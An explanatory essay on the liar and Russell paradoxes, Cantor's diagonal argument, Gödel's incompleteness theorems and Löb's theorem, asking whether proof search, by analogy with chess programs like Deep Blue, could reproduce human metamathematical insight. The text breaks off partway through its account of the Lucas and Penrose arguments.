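# Can search reproduce human insight into paradoxes?

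## What paradoxes, diagonal arguments and proof search are

A logical paradox is an argument that reaches a contradiction from assumptions and steps that nearly everyone accepts. Some paradoxes date from antiquity. Around 1900, mathematicians found that similar arguments threatened the foundations of mathematics. The work that followed led to some of the best-known theorems of modern logic, above all the two incompleteness theorems that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

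Gödel's theorems are about formal systems. A formal system is a precise language with axioms and inference rules, whose proofs a machine can check step by step. Someone who follows the theorems seems to stand outside the system and see something that no proof inside it establishes. Here, a metamathematical insight means a conclusion of that kind, reached by reasoning about a formal system instead of inside it. Proof search means mechanically exploring possible inference steps until they form a proof of the target statement. Whether a program could reach a metamathematical insight by proof search depends a good deal on what the insight consists of. Understanding that requires knowing how the paradoxes work and how closely the theorems resemble them.

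### Two paradoxes

The liar paradox needs only one sentence, L, which is "L is not true". If L is true, then L is not true, since that is its content. If L is not true, then the condition it describes holds, so L is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that the natural first reply, that some sentences are neither true nor false, may help with the version that has "false" in place of "not true". It does not help with L, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true.

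The argument relies on a principle that looks trivial. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. With ⌜A⌝ as a name for the sentence A, the principle is

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

Russell's paradox arises from an assumption of early set theory, that for any condition one can formulate, there is a set of all the things that meet it. In 1901 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". Let R be the set of all sets that meet this condition. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member of itself. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

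Very little of this reasoning is about sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* reduces it to a theorem of pure logic that holds for any relation F whatever:

¬∃y ∀x (Fxy ↔ ¬Fxx).

If Fxy means "y shaves x", the theorem implies that no village barber can shave all and only those who do not shave themselves. The proof is a single substitution of y for x.

We can resolve the barber paradox by concluding that there is no such barber. In *The Ways of Paradox*, the American philosopher Quine (1976) explains why R and L are harder to dismiss. No principle implies that the barber exists, but the principle about sets implies that R does, and the principle about truth seems to be part of what "true" means. Quine calls such cases antinomies, and holds that each one shows that "some tacit and trusted pattern of reasoning" has to change.

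### The diagonal argument

Russell did not find his paradox by staring at sets until one misbehaved. He got it from a proof technique that was about ten years old. In 1891 the German mathematician Georg Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, gave a short proof that some infinite collections do not fit into a list, even an infinite list with a first member, a second, a third and so on. His collection contained every infinite sequence built from two symbols. Cantor wrote m and w, but 0 and 1 do just as well. Suppose somebody offers a list that is meant to contain all of these sequences:

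| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | … |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | … |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | … |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Reading down the diagonal and swapping each digit produces the new sequence. It differs from sequence 1 in the first place, from sequence 2 in the second place, and from the millionth sequence in the millionth place, so it is not on the list. Adding it at the top doesn't help, because the same method applied to the longer list produces another missing sequence.

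Cantor saw that the argument does not need a list. Suppose each member z of a set comes with its own function, which gives every member x a value φ(x, z) of 0 or 1. Let g(x) be 1 if φ(x, x) is 0, and 0 if φ(x, x) is 1. Then g differs from each member z's function at z itself, so g does not come with any member. Any set therefore has more such functions than members. Each function picks out a subset, the members it gives a 1, so every set has more subsets than members.

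Russell believed in a set of absolutely everything, which conflicted with this result. The result implies that such a set has more subsets than members, yet each subset is itself a thing and therefore a member. Russell applied Cantor's method by matching each set with itself, and found that the diagonal leaves out the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

In general, a diagonal construction applies a list, function or formula to its own index or code to obtain an object that is not on the list or that refers to itself. Cantor constructed a sequence that is not on the list, while Gödel needed a sentence in arithmetic that refers to itself.

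### Proofs as numbers

The notation F ⊢ A means that the formal system F has a proof of A, and F ⊬ A means that it has none. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Under ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete.

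Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is the smallest standard system in discussions of incompleteness. It has seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds mathematical induction and is the usual system for whole numbers. When logicians study PA, PA is the object theory, and the system they reason in is the metatheory.

Gödel's idea was to let the object theory do part of the metatheory's work. Formulas are strings of symbols, and strings can be turned into numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* gives a small example in which the symbol 0 has the number 6 and the symbol = has the number 5. The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the series 6, 5, 6. Raise the first three primes to these powers and multiply:

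2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000.

Since every whole number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from its number. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so applying the same method to the sequence of their numbers gives each proof a number too. That number is very large, but nobody has to write it down.

Facts about formulas now become facts about numbers. In this coding the negation sign has the number 1. That a formula begins with a negation sign therefore comes to this: its code number is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Checking a proof is also a mechanical matter of comparing strings, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. From it one gets the provability predicate, an arithmetical formula that holds of the codes of provable sentences:

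Prov(y) := ∃x Prf(x, y).

If F proves A, then F also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code number of A. This is because the proof of A has a code number, and F can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. But if F does not prove A, F cannot in general prove that A has no proof. Confirming that no proof exists would require ruling out infinitely many numbers, and the incompleteness theorems arise from this asymmetry.

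### Self-reference without "this sentence"

Arithmetic has no word for "this", so the liar sentence does not translate directly. Some philosophers have doubted that "this sentence" refers to anything even in English. Quine reports their complaint: replace the words by a quotation of the sentence they stand for, and the result attributes falsity to the quoted sentence, no longer to itself. His answer was to build a sentence that does the job with quotation alone. Slightly shortened, it runs:

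"Yields a falsehood after its own quotation" yields a falsehood after its own quotation.

The sentence states that writing a certain seven-word phrase after its own quotation produces a falsehood. But the result is that same sentence, so it is true if and only if it is false. It refers to itself without using the word "this".

*Self-reference*, a set of logic notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, replaces falsehood in this construction with an arbitrary property P and gets a sentence that is true if and only if it has P. Two changes carry the construction over into arithmetic, where it gives the diagonal lemma. Code numbers replace quotations, and substituting a number for a variable replaces writing a phrase after its quotation.

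> **Diagonal lemma.** Let F be a formal system that contains Q. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that F ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives a short proof. Let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number n for the variable in the formula with code n. This operation is mechanical, so F can express and calculate it. Let B(x) be the formula "s(x) has the property A", and let k be its code. Substituting k for x in B gives the sentence D, which is "s(k) has the property A". But s(k) is the code of D itself, because D is the result of substituting k into the formula with code k. So D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝), and F can prove this because the only fact it needs is the value of s(k). Substituting k into the formula with code k is the step that corresponds to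 going down the diagonal of Cantor's table.

What happens next depends on the property. Suppose F had a formula for truth that obeyed the principle about snow. Apply the lemma to "not true", and out comes a liar sentence and with it a contradiction. A consistent system with enough arithmetic therefore has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences, a result that usually goes under the name of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. Gödel came upon it first, in 1930, while he was trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by means of arithmetic and kept running into the liar. Apply the lemma to "not provable" instead, and the result is a Gödel sentence G, a sentence provably equivalent in F to the statement that G has no proof in F:

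F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

This time the result is a sentence that F can neither prove nor refute, rather than a contradiction. *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and The Liar* (Serény, 2003) treats the theorems of Gödel and Tarski, and Alonzo Church's theorem that provability is undecidable, as different ways of resolving one abstract version of the liar paradox.

The lemma shows only that F can prove G equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable in F, not that the two have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore cautions against taking literally the common description of G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable.

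### The incompleteness theorems

> First incompleteness theorem. Let F be a formal system that contains Q, and let G be its Gödel sentence. If F is consistent, then F ⊬ G. If F is 1-consistent, then F ⊬ ¬G.

A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". This is a weak form of soundness, but it is stronger than consistency. The proof of the first half of the theorem takes four steps.

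1. Suppose F ⊢ G.
2. Then F ⊢ Prov(⌜G⌝), because F can verify any proof that exists.
3. But F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so from step 1 it also follows that F ⊢ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).
4. So F is inconsistent. A consistent F has no proof of G.

For the second half, suppose F ⊢ ¬G. Then F proves that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, no number does, so F has proved a false sentence of the kind that 1-consistency excludes. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the need to assume 1-consistency. He replaced "has a proof" with "has a proof, and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number". The resulting sentence is neither provable nor refutable in F as long as F is consistent.

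G cannot be proved in F, but adding G to F as a new axiom gives a stronger system that proves it in one line. That system has its own Gödel sentence, much as Cantor's longer list still has a missing sequence.

The second theorem concerns the sentence Con(F), which expresses that F is consistent. Con(F) is the sentence ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), where ⊥ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

> **Second incompleteness theorem.** Let F be a consistent formal system that contains Q and induction for formulas of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and let Con(F) be built from the standard provability predicate. Then F ⊬ Con(F).

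Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved essentially this version with the proof assistant Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. The clause about the standard predicate is necessary because if Con(F) is written with Rosser's modified notion of proof, F proves it easily and the theorem fails. Logicians have therefore identified three conditions that a provability predicate must satisfy for the theorem to hold. These derivability conditions are easier to read with □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝).

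| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If F proves A, then F proves that A is provable. | If F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ □A |
| D2 | F proves that whatever follows from provable sentences by one step of "if A then B; A; so B" is provable. | F ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) |
| D3 | F proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. | F ⊢ □A → □□A |

These conditions yield the second theorem as follows. F proves G → ¬□G, so by D1 and D2 it proves □G → □¬□G. By D3 it also proves □G → □□G. F therefore proves that if G had a proof, both □G and its negation would have proofs, so it proves □G → □⊥. It then also proves the contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, or Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

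The third result answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. He asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability, rather than to its own unprovability as G is, can be proved. Martin Hugo Löb settled the question in 1955.

> Löb's theorem. If the provability predicate of F satisfies D1, D2 and D3, then F ⊢ □A → A if and only if F ⊢ A.

F proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it also proves A. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable. The theorem is surprising because □A → A means only that A is true if F proves it, and one might expect a sound system to prove this for every A. Substituting ⊥ for A gives the second incompleteness theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(F).

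### What a search through proofs can reach

A proof is a finite string of symbols, and checking it is mechanical. So a program can find proofs without any cleverness by writing out all strings in order of length, checking each one, and printing the last line of every string that is a proof. Every theorem of F eventually appears, so if A is a theorem, a program that runs until it prints A will stop.

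If A is not a theorem, the program may run forever, and no amount of waiting will show whether a proof is still to come. The program can also search for a proof of ¬A. In a complete and consistent system, either A or ¬A has a proof, so this search always ends. Some useful theories have this property, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers. But a consistent system that contains Q is never complete. If PA is 1-consistent, a search in PA for a proof of G or ¬G runs forever. No smarter procedure can sort theorems from non-theorems in every case for such systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this result from the same diagonal construction.

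Finding a proof "sooner or later" can take too long to be practical. The twelve basic symbols in the coding scheme above form about 4 × 10²¹ strings of length twenty, nearly all of them gibberish. Real provers apply inference rules to formulas instead of spelling out strings at random, but the number of possible next steps still multiplies at each stage. They depend on pruning, which means discarding branches that provably cannot matter or that seem unpromising by some rule of thumb. Pruning by rule of thumb risks discarding the only branch that contains a proof.

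### Four things "insight into a paradox" can mean

Someone who remarks that Gödel saw what no formal system could see may have any of four achievements in mind, and they come apart.

The most obviously creative step is finding the self-referential construction, such as going down the diagonal or putting a formula's own code number into it. Nothing in the seven axioms of Q suggests doing that. Once somebody has had the idea, though, a program can follow it as a recipe and write out G from a specification of F. Gödel himself treated only the case of provability, and the general lemma apparently first appeared in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work in 1934.

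Proving the theorem that follows is a separate job, and often a much lighter one. Gödel announced the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. The mathematician John von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second. With the construction in hand, the rest took him about ten weeks. (Von Neumann was of course not a typical member of an audience.)

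A person can also accept the unprovable sentence G as true. If F is consistent, then G has no proof in F, and so G is true. But F already proves Con(F) → G, so a person who accepts G adds only the belief that F is consistent. That belief can be wrong. If F is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, and G is therefore false. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that it is, using a form of induction that PA does not have. But the system that the German logician Gottlob Frege designed as a foundation for arithmetic was inconsistent, and a reader in 1900 who trusted it would have "seen" the truth of its Gödel sentence, which was false.

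The remaining steps are noticing a contradiction and repairing it. Russell wrote to Frege about the paradox on 16 June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's main work was already in press. Frege understood at once, replied that his fifth basic law must be false (it implies that every concept has a corresponding set), and hurriedly added an appendix. But someone can write down a derivation without recognizing the paradox. In 1897 Cesare Burali-Forti derived a contradiction from the set of all ordinal numbers, which measure the length of well-ordered series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think he had found a paradox. He took his argument to prove that two ordinals need not be comparable in size. Cantor, who knew the same reasoning, took it to prove that there are too many ordinals to form a set.

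The repair is even harder to find from the derivation, because a contradiction shows that something must be given up but not what. Russell sorted objects into types, which makes it meaningless to ask whether a set belongs to itself. Modern set theory instead gives up the set of everything. For the liar, Quine describes a hierarchy of truth words with subscripts, true₀, true₁ and so on, each of which can be applied only to sentences whose own truth words have lower subscripts. He thinks every remedy is artificial, including this one, but adds that people may in time find the subscripts as natural as they now find convergent series, which would have looked just as contrived to Zeno.

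## The view that enough search can replace insight

Several founders of computer science thought that search could do a large part of this work. The case starts from the fact that we can also formalize reasoning about a formal system. For instance, PA proves Con(PA) → G, where G is PA's own Gödel sentence. A program that lists all the theorems of PA will therefore eventually print that implication, along with every instance of the diagonal lemma for PA. Anyone who "steps outside" a system to reason about it is working in a metatheory, which a machine can also search.

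On this view, Gödel's advantage over a search program was speed. Nobody expects blind enumeration to reach his theorem within the lifetime of the universe, so the proposal is only interesting if pruning can make up most of the difference. Its defenders can point to chess, where pruning and fast hardware allowed programs to catch up with human players.

### Ingenuity and patience

The mathematician Alan Turing described the extreme case in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which is making spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which is arranging propositions so that only easy intuitive judgments remain. The rules of a formal logic usually permit many next steps, and choosing the useful ones takes ingenuity. But Turing wrote that "ingenuity is replaced by patience" if every proof is just a search through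 a list of all theorems.

Despite that remark, Turing did not think patience could replace intuition. He held that no formal logic can wholly eliminate the need for it, and the "ordinal logics" of the title are an attempt to confine it to clearly marked steps. A machine that searches long enough will find the proof of Con(F) → G, but the belief that F is consistent has to come from somewhere else. Intuition can also be wrong. Turing calls its judgments "often but by no means invariably correct", and Frege's axioms seemed right to early readers but turned out to be inconsistent.

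By 1948 Turing was claiming more for search. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he observed that a great many problems have the form "find a number n such that…". Proofs and programs have code numbers, so looking for either is a problem of this kind. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, including a cultural search that the human community carries out as a whole. That fits the history of the diagonal argument rather well, since the route from Cantor through Russell to Gödel took about forty years and at least three people.

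Gödel was open to the idea. In a letter of 20 March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considers a machine that determines whether a given formula of first-order logic has a proof n symbols long. The machine could try every string of n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Let φ(n) be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs for the hardest formula. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) has to grow, and thought it "entirely possible" that it grows only like kn or kn² for some constant k. For n = 20, n² is 400, while Gödel's twelve symbols form about 4 × 10²¹ strings of that length.

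He wrote that mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to such a machine, "apart from formulating the axioms". The undecidability of provability would not prevent this, because it concerns proofs of any length. A mathematician could set the maximum proof length, n, so high that if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further.

The only limit Gödel could state was φ(n) ≥ kn. (The logician Sam Buss, commenting below another translation, *The Gödel Letter*, says he published a proof of this bound using a diagonal argument.) The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, the problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can, φ(n) grows no faster than some fixed power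 of n, though the power might be too high to be useful. If they can't, every machine is slow on some formulas, but the proposal could still work if a machine were fast on the formulas that people want to prove.

*Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* argues that Gödel's and Turing's approaches to the mind are parallel, though people usually contrast them. Their views on search are certainly close. Both were willing to let a machine look for proofs, but Turing excluded the judgments of intuition from its task, and Gödel excluded the choice of axioms.

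Neither of them had a program that searched for proofs selectively. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw introduced one, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. They compared it with blind enumeration, which they called the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce all the books in the museum. The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it or reduce it to something easier. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. All these theorems belong to the logic of "and", "or" and "not", where a truth table can decide whether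 any formula is a theorem. The program is therefore good evidence that rules of thumb can beat enumeration, but we can infer very little from it about whether search could find anything like Gödel's theorem.

### How a chess program avoids most of the search

Chess was a harder test for search. The American engineer Claude Shannon hoped that programming a computer to play chess would help with other problems, including building "machines capable of logical deduction". In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he points out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by working backward from the end of every possible game. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰. At a million variations per second, the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

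A practical program has to stop searching early and estimate how good each position is. Shannon's rough score counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and mobility. The program then uses minimax to choose a move. For each White move, it finds the Black reply that scores lowest for White, then picks the move for which that lowest score is highest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves with three replies to each, and the program scores the nine resulting positions. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

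Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work:

1. Score all three replies to the first move. The lowest score is +1, so White can already count on at least +1.
2. Start on the second move. Suppose the first reply scores −7. This move is now worth at most −7 to White, whatever the other two replies score, so skip them.
3. Start on the third move. If the first reply scores −6, skip the other two for the same reason.

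The program has scored five positions instead of nine. How many it can skip depends on the order in which it considers the moves. If it had started with the move worth −7, continued with the one worth −6 and left the best for last, it would have had to score all nine.

Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the general formula. With W moves in every position and a depth of D, counting each player's move separately, plain minimax scores W^D final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only

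W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For W = 3 and D = 2 this gives the five positions above. Chess has about 35 moves per position, so at depth 8 the full tree has 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.25 trillion. With ideal ordering the number is 3,001,249, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

Ideal ordering requires knowing the best move in advance, so programs approximate it by first trying captures, or moves that refuted other moves elsewhere in the tree. Good programs have searched trees within about 50 percent of the ideal size. A wrong guess about the order slows the search but never changes the answer.

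Shannon distinguished between type A programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, and type B programs, which follow only plausible moves but to greater depth. He expected more from type B, which is closer to how people play. In one of Adriaan de Groot's experiments, a chess master who thought aloud considered only 44 positions. But type B is riskier, because a move the program drops as implausible may be the winning one, and Marsland advises against most pruning of this kind. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was the most popular approach until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger.

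### Deep Blue

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about Gödel's theorem, self-reference and the mind. In it he speculated that a chess program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

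In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine offered a pawn, and Kasparov could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would regain the pawn six moves later. Kasparov won that match but lost another in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*. The Washington Examiner reports that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott admits he was wrong to tell students a year before the match that such a win was many years away.

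Hofstadter changed his mind after the 1996 game. "I used to think chess required thought", he told a reporter, in an article The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought one could play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within a decade, was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined brute force with selectivity. He conceded that he had expected selectivity to matter more. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to a pocket calculator.

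If a program found Gödel's theorem by search, one could also give Hofstadter's reply and conclude that the theorem had never required insight. That would be a point about the word "insight", whereas the proposal is about whether search can produce the result, as it did in chess.

Davis, writing between the two matches, makes the connection with Gödel explicit. He takes Hofstadter's real theme to be movement between an object level and a meta-level, and argues that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping outside the game to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses. A year later, that was no longer enough. Davis had allowed for this possibility, but maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still have creative capacities immeasurably beyond those of one who cannot. He may be right, but at least in chess, more search could outweigh the advantage of stepping outside the game.

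### From moves to inference steps

A program that works backward from a theorem faces something very like a game tree:

| Chess | Proof search |
|---|---|
| Position | The goals still to prove |
| Move | An inference step |
| The opponent's possible replies | The subgoals that the step creates |
| Checkmate | A finished proof, with no goals left |
| Score of a position | Estimate of how hard the remaining goals are |

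To prove "A and B", for example, one step replaces the goal with two subgoals, A and B. The program has to prove both, just as a winning move has to work against every reply. If it can refute one subgoal, it can drop the other. If it proves a goal in one way, it can ignore the alternatives. These shortcuts are alpha-beta pruning with only two scores, win and loss. (Google DeepMind's AlphaProof borrows its approach from the company's chess program AlphaZero.)

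Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe proof as a search for a path from known facts to the target, and the discovery of new patterns as a search through a vast and possibly infinite space. They treat human intuition as a heuristic that picks out promising regions but can miss important ones.

Proof search has too many possible moves from the start, because a statement about everything has infinitely many instances. Early methods had to generate these more or less blindly. In 1965 John Alan Robinson introduced the main remedy, which combines an inference rule called resolution with a matching procedure called unification. Resolution infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q or r". To prove a theorem, the program assumes its negation and looks for a contradiction. Unification finds values that make two expressions identical, so the program creates only instances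 it can use.

The barber paradox shows how much this can do. Let F(x, y) mean that y shaves x, and suppose some barber b shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves. For every x, this gives two statements:

- F(x, b) or F(x, x)
- not F(x, b) or not F(x, x)

A program that tried values of x one at a time might go through most of the village before reaching the barber, b. Unification instead compares F(x, b) with F(x, x) and finds that they become identical when x = b. The two statements then reduce to F(b, b) and not F(b, b), which is a contradiction. A routine for matching expressions thus produces the diagonal step, applying the barber's rule to the barber, although the program was given the rule ready-made.

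Other methods discard steps that would add nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives a simple example: everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R, so something is R. Combining all statements with one another gives a refutation of 21 lines, in which R(a) appears as a conclusion six times. Subsumption removes a statement when the program already has a more general one, so the program can drop R(a) once it has R(x). A set-of-support strategy forbids combining two of the original assumptions, because the assumptions alone usually can't produce a contradiction. Linear resolution, which always uses the most recent result in the next step, shortens the refutation to eight lines, four of which are the assumptions and the negated conclusion.

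Lemmas also make search difficult. A common way to prove B is to find some A such that both A and "if A then B" are provable. But nothing in B indicates which A to choose, and there are infinitely many candidates. In the 1930s Gentzen showed that pure first-order logic doesn't need this step, because every theorem has a proof built entirely from its own subformulas, which are its parts, with terms substituted for variables. This subformula property drastically reduces the choices. Hao Wang used it in 1958 in a program that proved over 200 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in about three minutes of computing, not counting input and printing.

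Searching without lemmas has a drawback, because lemmas often keep a proof short. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described theorems with short proofs whose lemma-free versions grow as fast as a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. In PA the subformula property fails altogether, because a proof by induction may need a stronger statement than the one it is meant to establish. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a proof of Gödel's theorem uses intermediate notions such as the provability predicate, and a search restricted to parts of the target would be poorly suited to finding them.

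A limit on proof length is less restrictive. The program looks for proofs of up to ten steps, then twenty, then forty, so it never rules out a proof permanently, but it may take far too long to reach one.

### Where the comparison strains

Proofs have no maximum length, unlike chess games, which Shannon limits to 6,350 moves because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. In a consistent system containing Q, there isn't even a way to compute a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If there were, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by checking every string up to that limit, which Church's theorem rules out. Defenders can answer, as Gödel did in 1956, that people don't find arbitrarily long proofs either. The proofs of the incompleteness theorems fit into an ordinary journal article.

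The infinite number of possible steps is a harder problem. Unification chooses values for variables well enough, but it doesn't determine which lemma to introduce or which statement to prove by induction. Formulas have code numbers too, so a program can search through possible lemmas, in the spirit of Turing's 1948 report. That search brings back most of the combinatorial explosion that the subformula property had removed.

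Scoring may be the biggest difference between searching for a chess move and searching for a proof. Shannon noted that solutions to problems like chess vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so a program that sees no checkmate can still choose a decent move. But nine tenths of a proof may be worth nothing if the whole difficulty lies in the last goal. Counting the remaining goals is a poor guide to progress, because a good step often replaces one goal with several easier ones.

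Chess scores can mislead as well. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose a queen but can delay the loss by pushing pawns into the path of a bishop. A program that looks eight half-moves ahead may score this as losing four pawns instead of the queen, because the queen's loss now falls beyond the moves it searches. The physicist Roger Penrose has used other chess positions to argue that such programs lack understanding. Deep Blue won with imperfect scores, so a proof search might also manage with imperfect scores if they were good enough. Programmers could write down the value of a rook, but nobody had a comparable list for half-finished proofs, and the more recent systems learn their estimates from data.

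In some ways proof search is easier than chess. There is no opponent, one successful path is enough, and a machine can check the result with certainty. A famous success from the 1990s relied on these advantages. Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations suffice to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins, Tarski and many of Tarski's students failed to settle the question. William McCune's program EQP found a proof that the equations do suffice. Much of its success came from a built-in way of treating x + y and y + x as the same expression. But people had supplied the target of the search by showing that it would be enough to find x and y with x + y = x.

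Such successes were rare. Avigad, in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, written before the results of 2025 and 2026, judged that automated reasoning had had "almost no impact at all on mathematics". Seventy years of better pruning had helped less with proofs than with chess. This is stronger evidence against the classical methods than against the proposal itself, which doesn't require the guidance to come from any particular source.

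Even a perfect theorem prover would need some way to choose what to prove. Turing's 1939 paper considers only how to establish whether propositions are true or false, and he admits in a footnote that this leaves out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". Chen and Jiang would treat that faculty as another search. But although a program can mechanically recognize a checkmate or a finished proof, there is no comparable test for whether the notion "has a proof in F" is worth defining.

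## The view that human insight is not a computation

Turing relied on intuition for the belief that a formal system is consistent. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that no machine could replace that intuition. If he was right, faster hardware and better pruning would not let search reproduce human insight, because people can recognize truths that no program could produce, however long it ran.

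### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism, the thesis that a machine could fully model the mind. He counts as a machine anything with a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. It may even choose at random, as long as it chooses among permitted steps. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. What it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
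2. A model of the mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, since minds can do so.
3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. We, standing outside the system, can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas's conclusion depends entirely on step 4, his claim that we can see that the Gödel sentence is true. In his later retrospective *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explains that Turing's theorem about machines is easier to prove and more directly relevant, but he used Gödel's theorem because it also raises the question of truth.

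Adding the machine's Gödel sentence as a new axiom doesn't help, since the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and Lucas then names something it cannot do. Turing had objected in 1950 that each such victory is over one machine, and that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replies that he doesn't need to, because he is asking whether some single machine can do everything a mind can, not whether minds are superior.

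### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski, in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), regards this version as essentially Lucas's. It has an extra step to deal with algorithms that nobody could understand:

1. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm.
2. If they could know the algorithm to be valid, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it is true, which the algorithm cannot establish.
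3. So the algorithm must be so complicated or obscure that they could never know it to be valid.
4. But that "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", since mathematicians build proofs from "simple and obvious ingredients".
5. So they are not following such an algorithm.

In step 2, Penrose says that people see that the Gödel sentence is true if they know that the algorithm is valid. Lucas does not set this condition.

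*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two further arguments. One of them starts from a sound formal system F that captures everything mathematicians can in principle establish:

1. If mathematicians knew that F was sound, they would see that its Gödel sentence G(F) was true.
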